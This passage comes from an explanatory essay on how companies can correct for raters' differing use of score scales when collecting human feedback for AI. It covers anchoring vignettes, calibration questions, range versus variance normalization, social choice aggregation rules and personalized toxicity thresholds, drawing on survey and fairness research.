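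The method depends on two assumptions. Cara breaks the first, which King and colleagues call vignette equivalence. It requires everyone to see the same level in each vignette, apart from random error. In King and colleagues' survey, it would fail if some people took a vignette to be about influence through elections and others took it to be about personal connections. The second assumption, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes and for what the researcher wants to measure. It would fail if people who feel inferior to the characters set a higher bar for their own influence than for the characters'.

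Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, devised tests of both assumptions. Vignette equivalence fails if some groups systematically see a larger difference between two vignettes than others do. To test response consistency, researchers need objective measures, such as tests of memory or movement, that show independently how people use the scale. Both assumptions were rejected among older people in England who rated their own mental and physical functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

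A company can run a partial check by adding a third anchor. If everyone agrees about the anchors and each person's scale is a straight line, the middle anchor should fall at the same corrected position for everyone. If answer 3 had been an anchor, Cara would have failed the check, because her corrected position for it is 2.00 and everyone else's is 0.33. Ben would pass even if he really thought all the answers were worse, because his scores are still a straight-line function of Ann's.

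Separating a rater's severity from real dislike is harder in AI feedback than in surveys. In a survey, people describe their own lives, which differ, and the vignettes used to correct for severity are the same for everyone. An anchor for AI feedback is just another answer, and a rater who dislikes chatbots' answers in general will probably dislike the anchor too. Correcting the rater's scores against the anchor then removes that dislike along with the severity.

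The choice of anchors therefore determines which opinions the correction preserves. If the anchors for Finn's medical scores are medical answers, and he is equally strict about those, the correction removes his strictness. If they are cooking answers, his strictness about medicine remains, but the company has to assume that he uses numbers the same way for recipes and drug doses. Anchors with an obvious flaw, such as a wrong sum, leave less room for differences of opinion, but they are less like the answers the company wants to compare.

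King and colleagues also describe a design in which only some people rate the anchoring vignettes, and the researcher predicts everybody else's use of the scale from characteristics such as age and education. This is unlikely to work for people who rate AI outputs, because background explains little of how people score. Benjamin and colleagues likewise found that scale use varied much more within demographic groups than between them. Each rater would therefore have to score the anchors.

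### Questions about circles and lines

Benjamin and colleagues generalized vignettes to calibration questions, meaning any questions whose true answer is the same for everyone. In some of theirs, which have nothing to do with opinions, people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how dark a circle was, how curved a line was, or how large a region was on a map of a fictional continent. Someone who gives higher numbers than others for the same circles probably uses higher numbers in general.

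The main survey included nine of these visual questions and nine vignettes, and had 3,358 respondents after quality checks. People who gave higher numbers for the visual questions also reported slightly higher well-being, and people who spread their visual ratings over more of the scale did the same with their well-being ratings. Both correlations are weak, at 0.12, partly because people's well-being really does differ.

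The correlations for the vignettes were 0.39 and 0.46. Vignettes may capture how people use numbers for questions about life, which circles cannot do. But people may fill in missing details from their own lives, so a happy person imagines a happier character. In that case, part of the correlation reflects real differences in well-being, and correcting for it would remove some of what the survey was meant to measure.

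Benjamin and colleagues describe a trade-off between visual questions and vignettes. Visual questions leave little room for opinion, but they correct only for rating habits that apply to every topic, which is the source of the three-fifths figure. Vignettes on the topic being rated could capture the rest, but with a greater risk of removing real differences. Even using visual questions requires assuming that differences in eyesight and screen brightness don't bias the results.

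There is some evidence that the correction for scale use works. Respondents also reported facts such as their height, both in ordinary units and on the 0–100 scale, and the two reports matched more closely after the correction. Correcting for scale use and random error together cut the variation in well-being by more than half. It barely changed how life satisfaction was related to demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the corresponding results for anxiety.

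The correction works for averages and correlations but not for individuals, whose corrected scores are noisy and biased with only 18 calibration questions. A paid rater who works on a project for weeks could answer many more, which might help explain Eva's scores. If she also scores circles 10 points lower than other people do, she is probably a severe rater. If she scores circles as everyone else does, it becomes more likely that she thinks poorly of chatbots' answers, though she may use low numbers only for text.

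### Asking for a decision as well as a score

Asking raters for a second kind of response can show what their scores mean to them. The simplest option is to ask whether the answer is good enough to send to a customer. If Ann scores an answer 70, Ben scores it 50, and both would send it, their scores probably express similar opinions. If only Ann would send it, they may really disagree.

Even on a yes-or-no question, two raters who think equally well of an answer can differ in severity, meaning how good it must be before they say yes. The Rasch model estimates this severity from their ratings. Describing a specific action helps, because "send this to a customer without changes" leaves less room for interpretation than "acceptable", but raters can still differ in how much they worry about a complaint.

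A general dislike of chatbots lowers a rater's opinion of all chatbot answers equally, so choices between two of them don't reveal it, but a choice between one of them and a fixed alternative can. Suppose the alternative is a short answer by a human expert, and all raters agree that its quality is 1.8. If Ben is merely severe, he agrees with Ann that the chatbot's four answers are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, so he prefers the first three to the alternative. If he uses the scale as Ann does, his scores mean that he values them at 3, 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so he prefers only the first.

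This works only if Ben and Ann value the alternative equally. If Ben dislikes long answers and the expert's answer is also long, his dislike cancels out again. So the alternative should lack the fault the company suspects he objects to. For Finn, it could be a one-line reply telling the user to see a doctor. If he prefers that reply to medical answers that other raters like, he is probably not just using low numbers. He might have unusual faith in doctors, but that would still be a real difference of opinion.

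The time a rater takes is another possible clue. Liu and Netzer (2023), cited by Kaiser and Lepinteur, propose using response times to address Bond and Lang's objection. People tend to decide faster when their opinion is far from the boundary between two answers, so a quick "acceptable" suggests a higher opinion of the chatbot's answer than a slow "acceptable" does. However, the time spent reading and checking facts could easily hide this effect.

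### What the slopes in PRISM contain

PEBS treats the offsets and slopes it corrects as differences in how raters use the scale. But Raj reports that the differences between raters' slopes in PRISM come mainly from differences in values. If so, using PEBS to put raters on a common scale would also adjust for differences in values, and so change how much each rater's opinions count.

A rater's values could affect the slope of their line. Suppose a reward model has learned from the pool that people like accuracy and warmth equally. Suppose also that the two vary independently and by the same amount. One rater gives 10 points for each unit of accuracy or warmth. Another also gives 10 points for each unit of accuracy but doesn't care about warmth. The second rater's line has a slope of only 5, because half of the variation in the reward model's score comes from warmth, which doesn't affect that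 person's ratings.

Under PEBS, the second rater would appear to compress the scale. Dividing that rater's scores by 5 would then turn one unit of accuracy into two units of reward, compared with one unit for the first rater. This would double the weight of the second rater's opinion about accuracy, even though both raters gave the same number of points for each unit of accuracy.

However, Raj's evidence does not fully support the claim that values dominate. The evidence is a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6, which compares the differences between raters' slopes with the noise in their ratings. A high ratio means that the slopes really differ and that the differences don't come from a few odd scores. But a rater who habitually stretches the scale would also produce a reliable difference, even with ordinary values. Like scoring the same answer twice, the ratio separates noise from lasting differences,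 whatever their cause.

Raj's discussion is also ambiguous, because it treats offset and slope differences as separate from reasonable disagreement about content, but lists differences in cultural values as one plausible source of those offset and slope differences. The equation for slopes shows why the same data can fit either a scale difference or a real disagreement.

PRISM offers few ways to tell a scale difference from a real disagreement. Its raters hardly ever scored the same answer, so an analyst can't check whether two raters ranked the same answers in opposite orders, or compare their severity on the same medical answers. PluriHarms is better suited, and its raters' reactions to different topics already suggest some differences in values. But Raj did not measure how much of the difference between slopes in PluriHarms comes from values.

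## When should a difference in scale be left in?

A company that can't tell a scale difference from a disagreement still has to decide whether to correct for it, and either choice determines how much each rater's judgments count. Suppose Hugo's scores run from 0 to 100 and Iris's run from 40 to 60. If the company averages their raw scores, Hugo's opinions count five times as much as hers. If it stretches her scores to the same width as his, both count equally, but Iris may really think the answers are all about the same, in which case stretching exaggerates her weak preferences.

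### Comparing strength of feeling

Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Lionel Robbins held that nobody can observe which is greater, so any claim that one is greater rests on a value judgment. John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. Harsanyi also considered a society in which each person and society as a whole choose consistently between gambles, and society is indifferent between options whenever everyone is. He proved that such a society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the proof doesn't supply the weights.

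The weights are hard to find because the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Alice's choices can show how her preference for coffee over tea compares with her other preferences, but not whether it is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

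One response is to equalize some statistical property of everyone's scales. The range rule makes the distance between a person's best and worst options the same for everyone. The variance rule gives everyone's scores the same standard deviation, as z-scores do.

A company could use such a rule because it believes that people's feelings are about equally strong. It could also use one to stop people with very strong feelings from dominating, or because it thinks there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger and it needs some common scale. Evidence about raters' feelings could refute the first reason but not the other two, which concern fairness and convenience.

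### Where the two rules disagree

Hugo, Iris and a third rater, Gita, score four answers to a question about back pain. Gita thinks a chatbot should never recommend a drug, and nothing else about the answers matters to her. Hugo and Iris both want useful advice and hold the same opinions. The range rule turns each rater's lowest score into 0 and highest into 1, and the variance rule uses z-scores. The last two columns add up the three raters' converted scores:

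| Answer | Gita | Hugo | Iris | Range rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general advice | 100 | 60 | 52 | **2.2** | 1.00 |
| B: detailed advice, with a drug | 0 | 100 | 60 | 2.0 | **1.14** |
| C: brief advice, with a drug | 0 | 80 | 56 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| D: refusal to answer | 100 | 0 | 40 | 1.0 | −2.21 |

Under the range rule, Gita prefers A to B by 1.0, while Hugo and Iris prefer B by 0.4 each, so she outvotes them both. Under the variance rule, her gap is 2.0 and theirs are 1.07 each, so they outvote her. The variance rule divides by the standard deviation, and Gita's is large relative to her range because all her scores are at the ends of her scale.

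Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think the range rule gives people like Gita too much power. They mostly discuss a parallel problem, how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. In their example, a woman is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Her form of utilitarianism caps how good an outcome can be at ten billion happy lives, and how bad at ten billion lives of agony. The range rule makes a lie as bad under the absolute theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. The rule therefore implies that she shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even though she is almost sure that she should.

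They also give two formal arguments based on the idea that everyone should have an equal say. In the first, a person's say is the distance between their scores and complete indifference. Ordinary straight-line distance leads to the variance rule, but a measure that counts only the largest deviation leads to the range rule. In the second, a person's say is how much they would expect to gain from a little more voting weight, and making that gain equal for everyone also leads to the variance rule. They favor the variance rule only tentatively, because the result depends on how one defines a say.

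Both rules can also change their pick when a losing answer is removed. Answer D, the refusal, comes last under either rule, but if the company deletes it, the range rule picks B instead of A, by 2.0 to 1.0. Without D, A becomes Hugo's and Iris's worst answer, so their objection to it counts for more. Hugo could get the same result by falsely scoring A at 0. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on this work, no normalization can avoid either problem if it respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship.

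A company can reduce the dependence on single answers by calculating each rater's range or standard deviation over everything they have scored. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer this broader version, partly because it lets people care more about some questions than others. Gita's scores could then have more influence on medicine than on poetry. But the calculation is fair only if the raters saw similar answers.

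### Why luck shouldn't decide

The psychometric case for removing severity doesn't require the severe rater to be wrong. Suppose half of a site's raters would flag a borderline post and half would pass it, and the site deletes the post if at least two of three randomly chosen raters flag it. If two users write the same post, there is a 50% chance that the site will delete one copy and keep the other. The random choice of raters is a poor reason for that difference, whatever one thinks about the post.

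In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, a shorter account of their hate speech project, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) call a rater's severity a "perspective". They expect raters with different severities to rate the same comment differently, and they warn that raters who agree may simply share a bias. They do need each rater to be consistent, so that one number can summarize how that person rates.

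This is a strong argument against leaving severity to chance, but it doesn't show that average severity is the right standard. The corrected score is roughly what a rater of average severity would give, and that average depends on whom the company hired. The company could also remove the effect of chance by giving every post to a panel with the same mix of severe and lenient raters, which would keep the severe raters' opinions in the result.

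### What a severe rater may know

Some raters may be severe about harmful content because they know more about the harm. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 random comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Holding other traits constant, people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, while people who had only seen others targeted had 0.78 times the odds. If someone with neither experience had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, the chance would be about 39% for a target and 25% for a witness.

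Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathize with the next victim, while witnesses compare each comment with worse ones they have seen. If so, witnesses are lenient because of their reference point, while targets are severe because of their experience. A correction that moves both groups' ratings to the middle would ignore this difference and remove the judgment of the people the filter is supposed to protect. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants reported their experiences after rating the comments, and rating them may have influenced their answers.

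Leniency can also come from values. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. If a pool contains many such raters, a correction toward its average makes everyone's scores for those posts more lenient.

Severity is not a reliable sign that a rater belongs to the affected group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters from the group a comment targets with raters from outside it. The outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asians. Insiders may sometimes recognize a joke or a reclaimed word that outsiders take for an insult. In those cases, keeping the outsiders' harsher ratings would let them overrule the people they mean to defend.

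Religion also complicates the argument that raters' severity should be kept because it reflects experience of harm. In Kumar's data, people to whom religion was very important had 1.84 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, a larger effect than having been a target. They were also much more likely to label comments as profane. A company that keeps one group's strictness and removes the other's is making a moral decision, even if it uses a statistical model to do so.

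### Scores with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sometimes there is no opinion to correct or preserve, although both sides assume there is one. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Normalization can make such scores more influential. Suppose a rater doesn't care which of four answers is best and gives them 50, 50, 50 and 51. After z-scoring, the last answer leads the others by 2.3, so a one-point slip would count for more than Gita's strongest preference, the gap of 2.0 between her best and worst answers. Shrinking each rater's estimated spread toward the average prevents the worst cases, but a rater who enters numbers at random across the whole scale would still have as much influence as a normal rater.

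Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want companies to check what a response contains before deciding how to combine it with others. They would drop or downweight responses with no opinion behind them, and improve the question when people make up an opinion on the spot. They accept that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time can have a real but weak preference. They would use methods for handling diverse values only on responses that pass the checks.

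In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters also saw more harm, so filtering out the less consistent ones would make the pool stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, raise two concerns about correcting for the quirks of human judgment. The "true" values that a correction is meant to recover may not correspond to anything real, and a company could use corrections to get rid of inconvenient feedback. One safeguard would be to set the rule for excluding or correcting raters before seeing how it changes the results.

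### Choosing the rule in the open

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the method of combining feedback deliberately and state what it is. Even if a company removed every trace of scale by keeping only rankings, it would still have to choose. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

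| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

C wins by the Borda count, which pooled comparisons approximate. A wins under a rule that eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then compares the other two. B wins under ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest of the three majorities here because the majorities form a cycle.

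A step that looks like routine data cleaning can change the rule for combining raters' preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers replace raters' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win instead of by their Borda count. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters ranked the answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, this would move A from second place to first.

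Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank the same answers and merging the rankings by a stated rule before any training. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to predict individual people's ratings, apply it to a representative sample of the public, and combine the predictions. If the predictions were accurate, the result would not depend on who signed up as a rater.

The rule for combining scores also affects whether raters gain by exaggerating. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 10 and two others give it a 6. The average is 5, but the first rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting a 0. The median stays at 6 whatever score that rater reports.

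Even if raters shared a common scale, a company would still have to choose a rule for combining their ratings. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities prefers the first answer. They add that one comparison per rater can't distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is sharply divided, but two can be enough under some conditions. A company therefore has to choose its rule before it collects feedback, or it may be unable to apply the rule it wants.

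If a company publishes its rule, people who would lose from it can at least object, which they can't do if the rule is a side effect of the training code. The company could still choose a bad rule, since publishing it doesn't show that it is right.

### One offset in three uses

Whether to remove an offset depends on what the scores are for. To rank two systems, a company needs only the difference between their scores, and a rater's offset cancels if that rater scores both systems equally often. Removing it is then harmless even if it reflects a sincere dislike of all chatbots, because that dislike doesn't favor either system. If a rater scores one system more often than the other, removing offsets makes the comparison fairer, as long as the raters are linked. Adjusting slopes takes more care because it can change which answer wins, as it did with Gita, Hugo and Iris.

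When a site sets a threshold for harmful content, the offset between raters may determine whether a comment is hidden. Suppose ten people score a comment's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the site hides it if at least three of them score it above 50. Seven people give it 40. The other three have been targets of harassment and score every comment 25 points higher than the rest do, so they give it 65, and the site hides it. Shifting each person's scores so that their average matches the pool's turns all ten scores into 47.5, and the comment stays up. This corrects a mistake if the three people just tend to use higher numbers, but if they recognize a harm that the others miss, it removes the only sign of that harm.

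A site that uses the average score avoids this problem, but its decision then depends on how many of the raters are targets. The average here is 47.5 with or without the correction, so the comment stays up. If five of the ten raters had been targets, the average would have been 52.5 and the site would have hidden the comment. Someone has to decide whose standard the threshold should represent, and fitting a statistical model won't settle it.

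A company needs the offset when it fits a filter to one user. Suppose one of the three strict people asks the site to hide everything they would score above 50. They would give the comment 65, but a filter that predicts the other raters' score of 40 would show it. The extra 25 points may come from the user's values or from a habit of giving high numbers. A filter that predicts 65 would serve this user well either way, as long as they chose the limit of 50 on the same personal scale. The company therefore doesn't need to separate scale from opinion here, as it would for the shared threshold.

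Kumar and colleagues tested personal thresholds using Perspective, a Google tool that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The filter was right about what people wanted to see 37% of the time with the best single threshold, and an average of 68% of the time with a threshold for each person. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers picked the single threshold to balance missed comments against false alarms, and it flagged nearly everything. Their figures imply that a filter that never hid anything would have been right about 65% of the time. They also seem to have chosen and tested each personal threshold on the same 20 comments, which would inflate its measured accuracy. Thresholds for demographic groups improved accuracy much less, by at most 21% in relative terms.

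### Small groups and shrinkage

A filter for one user often has few ratings to learn from, so it relies on shrinkage toward the average rater. This is a particular problem for small groups with unusual standards. Suppose 200 people all score comments 20 points higher than the average person, and each has given four ratings. With the weight of one half from the earlier example, the company estimates their offset at 10 points on average. If these users want to hide everything they would score above 50, the filter will still show them comments that the average person scores between 30 and 40, which they would score between 50 and 60.

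Random errors in individual estimates cancel out across a group, but this error doesn't, because shrinkage pulls every member in the same direction. Recruiting more members with four ratings each wouldn't reduce it. If the company is instead correcting scores for a shared ranking or threshold, half of the group's strictness stays in the result.

Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of the PRISM raters. Raj recommends a "minority-rater audit" when a decision depends on rare raters with extreme habits, but doesn't say how to do one. The overall improvement on PRISM held across 34 subsets of the data, including demographic groups. But that test measured the size of the errors, and a method can reduce a group's average error while still predicting most of its ratings too high, or most of them too low.

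A useful audit would therefore check the direction of the errors. The company could set aside some ratings from each group, predict them, and see whether the predictions are too low or too high on average. It should compare people who have given similar numbers of ratings, and count how many decisions the correction changes. With noise and offsets like those in PRISM, 30 people from a group, each with four ratings for fitting and four for testing, would be enough to estimate the group's average error with a standard error of about 3 points, so an error of 10 points would be easy to see.

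If the audit finds a problem, the company can collect more ratings from the group, or shrink its members' estimates toward the group's own average. The 200 people in the example have given 800 ratings in total, which is plenty to estimate that average. But the company has to know who belongs to the group, and many people would not want it to record information such as whether they have been harassed.
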